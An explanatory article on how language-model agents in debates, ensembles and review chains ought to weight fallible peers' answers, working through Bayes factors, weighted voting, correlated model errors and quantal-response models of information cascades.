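# When AI agents ignore or over-trust each other: telling miscalibration from sensible discounting of error-prone peers

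## Why the same behaviour can be a fault or good judgement

A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) that works on a task by itself, sometimes searching or running code, and gives an answer. Developers often put several agents on the same task, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. Whether this helps depends on how each agent responds to its peers, meaning the other agents whose answers, arguments or objections it sees before giving its final answer. An agent gains nothing from peers it disregards, and it adopts their errors if it follows them too readily. Either habit can be a fault, but an agent is right to give little weight to a peer that is often wrong.

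### Debate, ensembles and review chains

In a debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version with three copies of one model. Each copy first answers alone. In every later round, it receives the question, its own last response and the other two copies' responses, then answers again. The group's answer is the majority answer after three rounds. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses a more structured debate, in which agents solve logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The agents first assign a role to every character, then debate one character at a time, revising their assignments as they go, and finally vote.

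Commercial products work similarly. According to xAI's *Multi Agent* documentation, updated in November 2026, a request to one of its Grok models starts 4 or 16 agents that discuss the query, and a leader agent writes the answer. Users see only the leader's tool calls and final response, so they can't tell whether the leader considered a dissenting agent's view or ignored it.

In an ensemble, several models answer a question separately and a rule combines their answers. The simplest rule gives each model one vote. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prefer weights that increase with each model's reliability, meaning its probability of answering that kind of question correctly. In their toy example, three of five models favour a wrong answer. Equal votes select that answer, but weighting by reliability selects the right one. Giving some models almost no weight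 is therefore part of the method.

In a review chain, one agent produces something and another checks it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in a proposed code change in parallel, then verify them to filter out false alarms, so discarding some reports is part of the design. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain in which nobody could overrule the reviewer. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a second model read each draft without running it and returned the final program. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by Codex GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. With the roles reversed, it fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviewer repaired 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. A writer able to overrule that reviewer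 should have done so every time, unless it could tell the 3 repairs from the 13 breakages.

### Odds, log-odds and Bayes' rule

Specifying how much weight an agent should give a peer requires a scale on which evidence adds up, such as log-odds rather than probabilities.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1−p). A probability of 80% gives odds of 4 (four to one), and 50% gives odds of 1. Under Bayes' rule, you update the odds on new evidence by multiplying them by the number of times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this number the Bayes factor. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, credits Alan Turing with calling it the "factor" in favour of the claim.

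Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die (1/3 against 1/6), so every six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other result is four fifths as likely from the loaded die, so it cuts those odds by a fifth.

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Good sums up the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds", where the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the factor. The weights of separate pieces of evidence can be added if the pieces are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one piece doesn't help you predict the other. Two throws of a die meet this condition, but two agents that run the same model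 may well not.

A peer's answer is the same kind of evidence as a throw of the die. On a question with two options, a peer that is right 60% of the time is 1.5 times as likely to name an option if that option is correct as if it is wrong (60% against 40%), so its answer multiplies the odds on that option by 1.5.

### An agent that should never switch

If an agent is right 80% of the time on some kind of two-option question, and a peer who is right 60% of the time disagrees with it, the agent's answer still has about a 73% chance of being right. This assumes that their errors are independent and that neither is better at spotting one option than the other. The agent starts with odds of 4 on its own answer (log-odds of 1.39). The peer's answer divides those odds by 1.5 (subtracting 0.41 from the log-odds), which leaves odds of 2.67 (log-odds of 0.98).

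Counting gives the same result. In 100 such questions, on average:

| | Peer right | Peer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 48 | 32 |
| Agent wrong | 12 | 8 |

When each question has two options, the agent and its peer disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. This happens on 44 questions, and the agent is right on 32 of them, or 73%. Switching to the peer's answer each time would correct 12 answers and make 32 wrong. The agent should therefore keep its answer whenever they disagree, but with less confidence than before.

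No policy that used only the two answers could have scored higher than this agent's. But someone who read the log of answers without knowing the two reliabilities could easily describe the agent as unable to take correction. The log shows 44 disagreements, and the agent never changed its answer. The record looks worse alongside the answer key, because the agent got 20 questions wrong and its peer had given it the right answer to 12 of them.

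The log also doesn't show that the agent used good judgement. An agent that ignores its peer and stays at 80% leaves the same record as one that drops to 73%. The two differ in peer weight, which is how far a peer's answer moves an agent's log-odds, divided by how far it should move them under Bayes' rule. Peer weight is 1 for the agent that drops to 73% and 0 for the agent that stays at 80%. The difference starts to matter when the agent reports its confidence to someone who acts on it, or when more peers answer. Four independent peers of this quality, all disagreeing with the agent, should lower its confidence to 44%, at which point it should switch answers.

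The same table shows that the peer should defer to its partner every time. The peer is right 60% of the time and its partner 80%, and switching in all 44 disagreements corrects 32 wrong answers and loses 12 right ones. Its log would show it dropping those 12 right answers only because its partner disagreed, which looks too deferential but is the best the agent can do. Similar reasoning may explain one result from Wu and colleagues. When the majority of a team was wrong, one of the weaker models reached the right answer in only 3.6% of cases, against 30.0% and 34.4% for two stronger ones. The weaker model may have deferred too much, but the figure covers only the cases in which the majority was wrong, and a weak agent that cannot identify those cases may do well to follow the majority every time.

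When there are two options and the peer is independent, an agent should switch to the peer's answer if the peer's reliability is higher than the agent's own confidence. Yang and Yeung (2026) base a test for language models on this rule in *Resist, Update, Reject*. An agent that is 70% sure of its answer should switch when a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, but an agent that is 80% sure should not. They call it fixation when an agent never revises its answer, and gullibility when it revises even for a source no better than a coin toss.

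### Five explanations for one log

An agent that ignores its peers, or one that follows them too readily, may be doing so for any of five reasons.

- It allows correctly for peer error: the 80% agent keeps its answer against the 60% peer.
- It has a wrong belief about peer error: an agent that is 80% sure takes a peer who is right 90% of the time for a coin-tosser, and keeps an answer it should have dropped.
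- Its own choices are noisy: on a second look it gives a different answer that happens to match a peer's, and it would have done so without seeing the peer.
- It fails to see what its peers have already taken into account: three peers agree and it counts three votes, though two of them copied the first.
- Something unrelated to evidence pulls it: it defends a paragraph labelled as its own earlier answer, and would have rejected the same paragraph under a peer's name.

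Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents reconsider questions on which they had disagreed, without showing them any peer's answer, and 37% of the answers still changed. Without a control like this, anyone who counts changed answers after a debate will mistake some of this noise for persuasion.

An agent that overlooks what its peers have already taken into account can trust them too much or too little. Batra and colleagues point out that three agreeing agents may be three pieces of evidence or one decision that the others copied, and an agent that cannot tell which will follow too readily. The opposite happens in review chains when a writer dismisses a reviewer's objection because of an argument the reviewer had already read. The reviewer weighed that argument before objecting, so the writer counts it twice.

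The example of the labelled paragraph comes from a real experiment. Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the receiving agent's own previous one, without changing a word, and all three models they tested leaned further towards it. The agents in each debate were copies of one model, so the label carried no information about who was more likely to be right. A stated track record, by contrast, is evidence about reliability, and in the same experiments it influenced the models more than a professor's title did.

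Telling these explanations apart matters because they call for different repairs. Stating a peer's track record may correct a wrong belief, but it does not help an agent whose answers change even without peer input. If agents copy each other's answers, the repair is to change who sees what, and when. An agent that already allows correctly for peer error needs no repair, and instructing it to defer to its peers would do harm. If the 80% agent obeyed fully, its score would fall to 60%. Several causes can act at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

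### Judging the agent by what it knew

Rational discounting means giving a peer little weight because the agent's available information shows that the peer deserves little. Miscalibration is a systematic gap between the weight an agent gives a peer and the weight its available information warrants. Neither depends on who turned out to be right. On 12 questions in 100, the 80% agent keeps its own answer when the peer's is correct, and it is not miscalibrated on any of them.

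Psychologists who study how people take advice have faced the same problem. In a typical experiment, people estimate some quantity, see an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 data sets, puts the average revision at 39% of the way towards the advice. Researchers usually consider this too little, because averaging two imperfect estimates, which means moving 50% of the way, tends to reduce error. But the 50% standard suits people whose adviser is about as accurate as they are, and those with good grounds for thinking themselves better should move less. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* addresses whether people can be said to discount advice when they may have no idea how accurate it is. It argues that averaging is often the best strategy, though further information may justify unequal weights. Averaging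 is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about either party, but people are rarely in quite that position because, as *Advice Taking in Decision Making* notes, they have access to the reasons behind their own opinion and not to the adviser's.

A better standard is the weight that the evidence about each adviser supports. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* calculates this weight with a Bayesian model. Its participants adjusted to the adviser's quality, so they had at least some of the relevant information. Yet they gave advice less weight than the model calculated, and moved less than halfway even towards advisers more accurate than themselves. The same people, on the same task, showed both rational and miscalibrated discounting. With language models, an experimenter can make the standard more precise by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt.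 *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) does this, then compares each language model's shift in log-odds with the shift Bayes' rule requires.

Many agents aren't told how reliable their peers are. If an agent doesn't know that one peer is right 90% of the time and another 55%, and has no way to find out, it cannot be at fault for treating them alike. The system may still give bad answers, and its designer may well want to fix that, either by stating track records in the prompt or by weighting the answers outside the agents. Rozza and colleagues take the second approach, estimating each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement across many questions, without an answer key.

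If agreement alone can reveal who is reliable, an agent with hundreds of its peers' past answers in its context has some evidence of their reliability, unlike an agent meeting its peers for the first time. It therefore has less excuse for misjudging them, even if no one has stated their accuracy. Available information has to include what an agent could reasonably infer from what it has seen, though how much inference to expect is partly a matter of judgement.

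## The weight a fallible peer deserves

In the examples so far, each question had two options and the agent knew how reliable its peer was. Many real questions have four options or an open-ended answer. Peers are also more likely to make some mistakes than others, so two peers who agree may both have made the same one. Bayes' rule covers all of these cases, but these differences can change whether an agent should keep its answer.

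### One answer among several options

Suppose a question has K options, one of which is correct. A peer picks the correct option with probability r, its reliability, and otherwise picks each of the K−1 wrong options with equal probability. When the peer names option A, the agent has to work out how much this should raise the odds of A against another option, B.

If A is correct, the peer names A with probability r. If B is correct, A is one of K−1 equally likely mistakes, so the peer names A with probability (1−r)/(K−1). Dividing r by (1−r)/(K−1) gives the factor by which the odds on A should rise, r(K−1)/(1−r). Any other option could stand in for B without changing the result, so the same factor applies to the odds on A against all the other options together. In log-odds, the peer's answer should add

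log( r(K−1) / (1−r) ).

An agent whose log-odds move by exactly this amount has a peer weight of 1. With two options the formula reduces to log(r/(1−r)), which gives the 0.41 used earlier for a 60% peer. With four options it gives:

| Peer's reliability | Factor on the odds | Shift in log-odds | An option the agent had put at 10% rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 3 | 1.10 | 25% |
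| 80% | 12 | 2.48 | 57% |
| 95% | 57 | 4.04 | 86% |

The shift is zero at 25% because a peer that guesses at random scores 25%. Such a peer picks A a quarter of the time whether or not A is correct, so its choice gives the agent no information. Below 25%, the shift is negative because the peer's choice of A is evidence against A.

A peer that is right half the time is useless on a two-option question, but on a four-option question its answer triples the odds that the option it names is correct. This is because its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, so it names any given wrong option only a sixth of the time. An agent that dismisses this peer as no better than a coin toss gives it too little weight.

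### Common and rare mistakes

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) drops the assumption that a peer's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. It takes the log-odds that the peer is right and subtracts the logarithm of how often the peer gives this particular answer when it is wrong. If errors are spread evenly, that frequency is 1/(K−1), which gives the formula above.

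Suppose a peer answers four-option questions correctly 80% of the time. When the correct answer is B and the peer gets it wrong, it names A 90% of the time, and C and D 5% each. If the peer names A, the odds on A against B should rise by a factor of 0.8/(0.2 × 0.9), or 4.4. If it names C, the odds on C against B should rise by a factor of 0.8/(0.2 × 0.05), or 80. The even-error formula gives 12 in both cases. An answer of C is stronger evidence against B because the peer rarely names C when B is correct.

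The error pattern matters even more when a question has no list of options. In Kawada and Kellis's example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. If a peer is right 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 possible answers, its report should multiply the odds on 137 by about 1,500. But carrying one ten too many gives 137. If that slip accounts for 30% of the peer's errors, the correct factor is 5.

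Language models favour particular mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. A 60% match would occur if each model, when wrong, chose the same tempting option about 75% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two. If a peer with this pattern of errors is right 80% of the time, its answer should multiply the odds that the option it names is correct by about 5 for the tempting option and by about 33 for either of the others.

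*ClinEdge* (2026) later supported the same conclusion. It tested seven systems on difficult patient cases, and a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

An agent without an answer key can still guess which option is tempting, because it's often the one the agent nearly chose itself. If its peers resemble it, a peer that names this runner-up should shift the agent's log-odds less than a peer that names an option the agent had hardly considered. The agent's initial odds already include its own inclination toward the runner-up, and a similar peer's inclination adds little evidence. The runner-up may still end up ahead, since it started with higher odds.

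### The same peer, two different agents

A peer's answer should shift every agent's log-odds by the same amount, as long as the peer's errors are unrelated to the agent's own. Whether an agent should then switch answers depends on its initial log-odds.

Suppose a peer is right 80% of the time on four-option questions, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options, and it names a different option from the agent's. An agent that was 50% sure of its own answer, and had split the rest evenly, should now put the peer's option at 71% and its own at 18%. An agent that was 95% sure should still put its own answer at 80%, and the peer's at 17%. Both agents have a peer weight of 1, though only the first switches. If the peer's errors and the agent's remaining probability are both spread evenly, the agent should switch when the peer's reliability is higher than its own confidence, however many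 options there are.

Kawada and Kellis also calculate when a peer helps an agent that responds to the peer's answers in the same way however reliable the peer is. They use the agent's accuracy when it works alone (G), when it sees a correct answer from the peer (P⁺), and when it sees a wrong one (P⁻). The agent gains from the peer only if the peer is right more often than (G − P⁻)/(P⁺ − P⁻).

Suppose a weak agent scores 50% alone, 90% after seeing a correct peer answer and 20% after seeing a wrong one. It gains from any peer that is right more than 43% of the time. A strong agent that scores 90% alone, 98% after a correct answer and 60% after a wrong one gains only if the peer is right more than 79% of the time. A peer that is right 70% of the time would therefore raise the weak agent's score to 69% and lower the strong agent's to 87%. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, identical evidence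 likewise improved weaker models and harmed stronger ones. An agent that weighed its peers correctly would never lose on average by seeing their answers, so the strong agent's loss indicates miscalibration. An instruction such as "trust this tool" can't suit both agents, because the right amount of trust also depends on the agent's own accuracy.

### The optimal weighted vote

The same arithmetic gives the best way to combine an ensemble's votes. If two options, A and B, start at even odds, each member that votes for A adds its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), to a total, where p is that member's reliability. Each member that votes for B subtracts its log-odds. The ensemble should choose A if the total is positive.

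Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof that no other rule is right more often if the members err independently and both options are equally likely at the outset. The proof pairs each pattern of right and wrong members with its opposite. The two patterns produce the same split of votes with the sides reversed, so a rule can get only one of them right. Weighting by log-odds always gets the more probable pattern right.

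Three members with reliabilities of 90%, 60% and 60% would have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker members have a combined weight of 0.81, so the strong one should outvote them even when they both disagree with it. In those cases, it's still right 80% of the time. With one vote each, the ensemble would be right 79% of the time, 11 points worse than its best member alone. It would take six 60% members, all in agreement, to outweigh the 90% one.

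*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to K options, using the weights log(r(K−1)/(1−r)) derived above. It proves that the weighted vote is more accurate than its best member unless that member's weight is at least the sum of all the others. With four options, the weights in the example become 3.30, 1.50 and 1.50, so the 90% member still outvotes the two 60% members, but three 60% members would now outvote it. Their agreement is stronger evidence than it was with two options because independent errors would seldom land on the same one of three wrong options.

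That extra credit is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Ai and colleagues shuffle the option labels at random to spread each model's errors evenly across the wrong labels. But two models prone to the same wrong answer will still choose the same label after the shuffle.

When all members are equally reliable, the weights are equal and a simple majority is optimal. When they differ widely, the best member alone can do better than a simple majority, as the 90% member did above. An agent in a debate, like the vote counter, has to choose how much weight to give each answer, including its own.

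### Learning reliability from a record

A peer that is right 70% of the time could easily get 8 of 10 cases right by chance. An agent that knows only that record therefore shouldn't assume the peer is 80% reliable.

How much an agent should allow for luck in a peer's record depends on what it believed before it saw the record. Suppose it considered every reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely. After k correct answers in m cases, the probability that the peer gets the next one right is then (k+1)/(m+2). For 8 out of 10, that is 9/12, or 75%. On a two-option question, the peer's answer should therefore multiply the odds of the option it chose by 3, whereas the answer of a peer known to be 80% reliable would multiply them by 4. If the peer disagrees with an agent that is 78% sure of its own answer, the agent should keep that answer, although it would switch if it treated the peer as 80% reliable.

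| Record | Raw share | Reliability to assume |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 75% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 79% |

The correction matters most for short records. Without it, a peer whose record is a single correct answer would be treated as infallible and given infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the corrected weights are the best possible when the initial beliefs describe the population of peers. In their simulations with five voters, weights based on raw percentages needed about 60 past cases per voter, on average, to outperform a cruder rule that weighted each voter by how far its share of correct answers exceeded one half.

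Assuming that all reliabilities are equally likely isn't always sensible. If an agent knows that most models of this kind score around 80% on this kind of question, a peer that gets 8 out of 10 right has done as expected, and 80% is the right estimate. An agent that then pulls its estimate for every peer towards 50% is discounting them for a risk that its other information has largely ruled out.

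### When agreement is worth less than it looks

An agent is 80% sure of its answer to a two-option question. Two peers, each right 70% of the time, both give the other answer. If the peers err independently, the agent should divide its odds of being right by 7/3 for each peer, which takes them from 4 to 0.73. The peers' answer now has a 58% chance of being right, so the agent should switch. If one peer copied the other, the agent has only one piece of evidence and should divide once. Its odds fall to 1.71, a 63% chance of being right, so it should keep its answer.

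Often the agent doesn't know whether one peer copied another. It should then keep its own answer if, before reading theirs, it put the chance of copying above about 21%. A fairly mild suspicion is enough because peers are more likely to agree when one has copied, so seeing them agree should make the agent more suspicious.

Most real cases lie between independence and copying. Two models may have read the same misleading web page and drawn partly different conclusions from it, so the second still adds some information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether language models give this kind of evidence the right weight. A hidden fact is either 0 or 1. Two sources each report on it three times, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly one source's reports tend to be right or wrong together, from a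 correlation of 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). The prompt included all these numbers, the initial probability and the source of each report, so each of the 2,976 cases had an exact correct answer.

When all three of a source's reports agree, they should count as 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 at full dependence. At a correlation of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much.

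Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 cases. GPT-6 Luna moved only about 28% as far from the initial probability as it should have. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted at every level and treated three copies as nearly three separate reports, an error that people make too. Opus and Sol had some reasoning switched on and the others had it off, so the settings may explain the gap as much as the models do.

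Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and count it once. This is right for copies and wastes information otherwise. Its effect on Haiku changed sign along the way:

| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight | Haiku's typical error, no instruction | Haiku's typical error, "count once" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
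| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 12 points | 21 points |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.6 | 14 points | 16 points |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 | 15 points | 11 points |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 18 points | 3 points |

The errors are root-mean-square distances from the exact probability, in percentage points. Opus and Sol followed the "count once" instruction perfectly, which raised their error from almost zero to 21 points when the reports were independent. Luna mostly did not follow it, and its error in that condition fell slightly, from 28 points to 25. A milder note, which explained that copies add nothing and warned against both over-counting and under-counting, did almost no harm to any of the four models' accuracy, but it helped Haiku much less than "count once" did when the reports were copies.

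These models knew exactly how the reports depended on each other, which agents in a debate rarely do. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, the researchers withheld the correlation and described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had previously matched it in all 998. These misses aren't miscalibration in themselves, because the models no longer had the information the answer required, but they do suggest that the near-perfect scores depended on knowing the correlation.

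### How often different models make the same mistake

An agent that doesn't know how much its peers' errors overlap can start from measurements of the overlap between models in general. Researchers usually report the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions. In the two-peer example, the agent should keep its own answer if the correlation between the peers' errors is above 0.21, assuming its own errors are unrelated to theirs.

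Current models' errors are often correlated well above that level. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so using different providers did not make errors more independent. At a correlation of 0.42, the agent that is right 80% of the time should keep its answer against two peers that are each right 70% of the time, with 55% confidence.

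Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differ. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download), with a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, at about 66%. Adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3%.

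A common summary of such overlap is the effective number of independent peers, n/(1+(n−1)ρ), where n is the number of peers and ρ is their average correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

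The formula is only a rough guide to how much weight agreement deserves. For three reports with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 1.88, while Shao and colleagues' exact figure is 1.70. Some overlap arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. An agent that recognises a hard question can allow for this by assuming that every peer is less reliable on it. Kohli used disagreement among 100 human annotators to estimate how hard each item was, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges.

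Choosing peers for their independence has limited value if they are inaccurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims. In one of their comparisons, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By the formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Cutting one model's error rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, does slightly better, at 8.1%.

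Correlations between pairs of models can also miss questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers to 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation. An agent that only chooses among its peers' answers will get those problems wrong however it weights them. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, though, and a few errors in the answer key would be indistinguishable from problems that every model got wrong.

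## Noisy choices and the discount they justify: quantal response

A peer can be wrong because it has poor information, or because it has good information and sometimes acts against it. Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play strategic games, has a standard model of the second kind of error, called quantal response. The model can also be used to work out how much less weight a peer's answer deserves because of these errors.

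### Choice sensitivity

Suppose one option has an expected payoff that is higher than another's by x. A perfect chooser always takes the better option. Under the logit choice rule, an agent takes it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λx)),

where λ is the agent's choice sensitivity. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, whatever the payoffs. As λ grows, it takes the better option more often, and it always does so in the limit. In between, cheap mistakes are more common than costly ones. An agent with λ = 5 takes the worse option 38% of the time when that costs it 0.1, but only 1% of the time when it costs 0.9.

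The value of λ depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying every payoff by some number divides the fitted λ by the same number (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*). When payoffs run from 0 to 1, estimates of λ for people range from about 4 to 16 (*Test-Time Compute Games*, 2026), so a λ of 5 on that scale describes a fairly noisy but ordinary person.

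### Allowing for everyone's noise

In a game, a player's best choice often depends on what the other players will do, and those players make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that players choose noisily and expect others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), those expectations match how often the others choose each option.

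In an example adapted from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, two people choose separately between two places. The first place pays 1.25 minus the probability that the other person goes there, and the second always pays 0.5. Without noise, each goes to the first place 75% of the time, which makes the two places equally good. But noisy choosers split evenly between equally good options, so they would not go there 75% of the time. With λ = 5, expectations and behaviour match when each person goes to the first place 64% of the time, because it then pays 0.113 more than the second, and that difference leads noisy choosers to pick it that often.

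QRE assumes that players make mistakes in their choices but know how often others make them. A player who gives an error-prone peer less weight is therefore discounting rationally.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that QRE can fit any behaviour, even under strong restrictions on the errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reply that this requires errors that are correlated or distributed differently for different options, whereas researchers normally assume independent errors with the same distribution for every option. Under that assumption, players must choose the better option at least half the time, and a single λ has to fit several versions of a game. A noise model explains why an agent ignored its peers only if it also predicts how that behaviour changes when the evidence or the stakes change.

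### Why perfect reasoners stop using their own evidence

In the information-cascade game, agents learn from one another's choices. One of two answers, A or B, is correct, and each is equally likely at the start. Every player receives a private signal that points to the correct answer with probability q. The players then guess in turn, each seeing all earlier guesses but nobody else's signal. A correct guess earns a payoff of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0.

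Suppose that q is 2/3, nobody makes mistakes, and players break ties by following their own signal. The first player follows their signal, so a guess of A reveals a signal for A. If the second player's signal favours B, the evidence is tied and they guess B. A second guess of A therefore reveals a second signal for A.

The third player now has evidence of two signals for A. Even if their own signal favours B, A has a 67% chance of being correct, so they should guess A. They would make the same guess with either signal, so the fourth player learns nothing from it. The fourth player is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them. This is an information cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. An observer's belief in A stays at 80% however many more people guess A, and one cascade in five settles permanently on the wrong answer.

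### How far a noisy guess should move belief

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2004), in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, added logit choice to this game. Let π be a player's belief that A is correct, after taking into account their signal and the earlier guesses. Guessing A then has an expected payoff of π and guessing B has 1−π, a difference of 2π−1. The logit rule becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1−2π))).

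The public belief p is the probability that an observer who has seen only the guesses gives to A. After another guess of A, Bayes' rule changes it to

p × P(guess A if A is correct) / [p × P(guess A if A is correct) + (1−p) × P(guess A if B is correct)].

To find the probability that the player guesses A in each case, the observer averages over the two signals the player might have received.

Take q = 2/3 and λ = 5. A first player whose signal favours A has π = 2/3, so they guess A 84% of the time. With a signal for B, they guess A 16% of the time. If A is correct, two thirds of first players receive a signal for A, and the overall chance of a guess of A is

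2/3 × 84% + 1/3 × 16% = 61%.

If B is correct, the chance of a guess of A is 39%. The public belief in A starts at 50%, so seeing a guess of A should raise it to 61%, compared with 67% without noise. In log-odds, the correct shift is 0.46 instead of 0.69, or about two thirds as much.

An analyst who ignored noise would use 0.69 as the benchmark. A second player who updated perfectly would then appear to have a peer weight of 0.67, and the analyst would conclude that the player underweights its peer. Against the correct benchmark, the player's peer weight is 1.

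The right discount varies with λ:

| λ | First player follows own signal | Belief in A after a first guess of A | Shift as a share of the noise-free shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 66% | 55% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 61% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 93% |
| No noise | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The right discount also varies with the quality of the signal. If signals are right only 5/9 of the time, a first player with λ = 5 follows theirs 64% of the time, because going against it lowers their expected payoff only slightly. Their guess should shift an observer's log-odds by only 27% as much as a noise-free guess would, so no fixed discount for "noisy peers" would be right in both cases.

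The 61% in the example is the first player's reliability, and the formula log(r/(1−r)) gives the same shift of 0.46. A track record therefore already includes the peer's noise, and an agent that knows the record shouldn't discount for noise again. An agent needs the extra step when it knows how good a peer's evidence is but not how dependably the peer acts on it. For instance, a reviewer may have complete test results and still misreport them.

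Noise also changes what later players should do. With λ = 5, a second player whose signal favours B no longer faces a tie after a first guess of A. They should put the probability of A at 44% and lean towards their own signal. After two guesses of A, the public belief in A is 68%, and a third player whose signal favours B should put it at 52%. Following the others is still the better choice, but only slightly, and a noisy player in that position breaks the cascade 46% of the time, compared with 4% for one whose signal favours A.

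The break is therefore strong evidence about the player's signal. If the third player guesses A, the public belief rises only from 68% to 72%, but a guess of B lowers it to 55%. Information keeps accumulating, and Goeree and colleagues prove that the public belief eventually converges on the correct answer.

### What people did

Goeree and colleagues ran the game with students at Caltech and UCLA in 2002 and 2003. The computer hid one of two urns, each containing nine balls. In some sessions the urns held 5 balls of one colour and 4 of the other, which gave signals an accuracy of 5/9. In others they held 6 and 3, for an accuracy of 6/9. Each player saw the colour of one ball, then the players guessed the urn in sequences of 20 or 40. A correct guess earned $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10.

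A cascade formed in all 322 sequences. Without mistakes, each would have lasted to the end, but cascades broke in 297 sequences (92%). Most sequences went through several cascades. Cascades lasted more often when signals were better. One formed and held to the end in 20 of 150 sequences with signals of 6/9, compared with 5 of 172 with signals of 5/9. The noise-free theory predicts almost no difference.

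Players who broke a cascade had a private signal against it in 84% of cases on average, with averages from 78% to 87% across the four combinations of accuracy and length. Random guessing would have produced a much lower share. The pattern fits logit choice, in which players mostly make the mistakes that reduce their expected payoff least. In the λ = 5 example, 89% of the breaks by a third player would come from players with a contrary signal.

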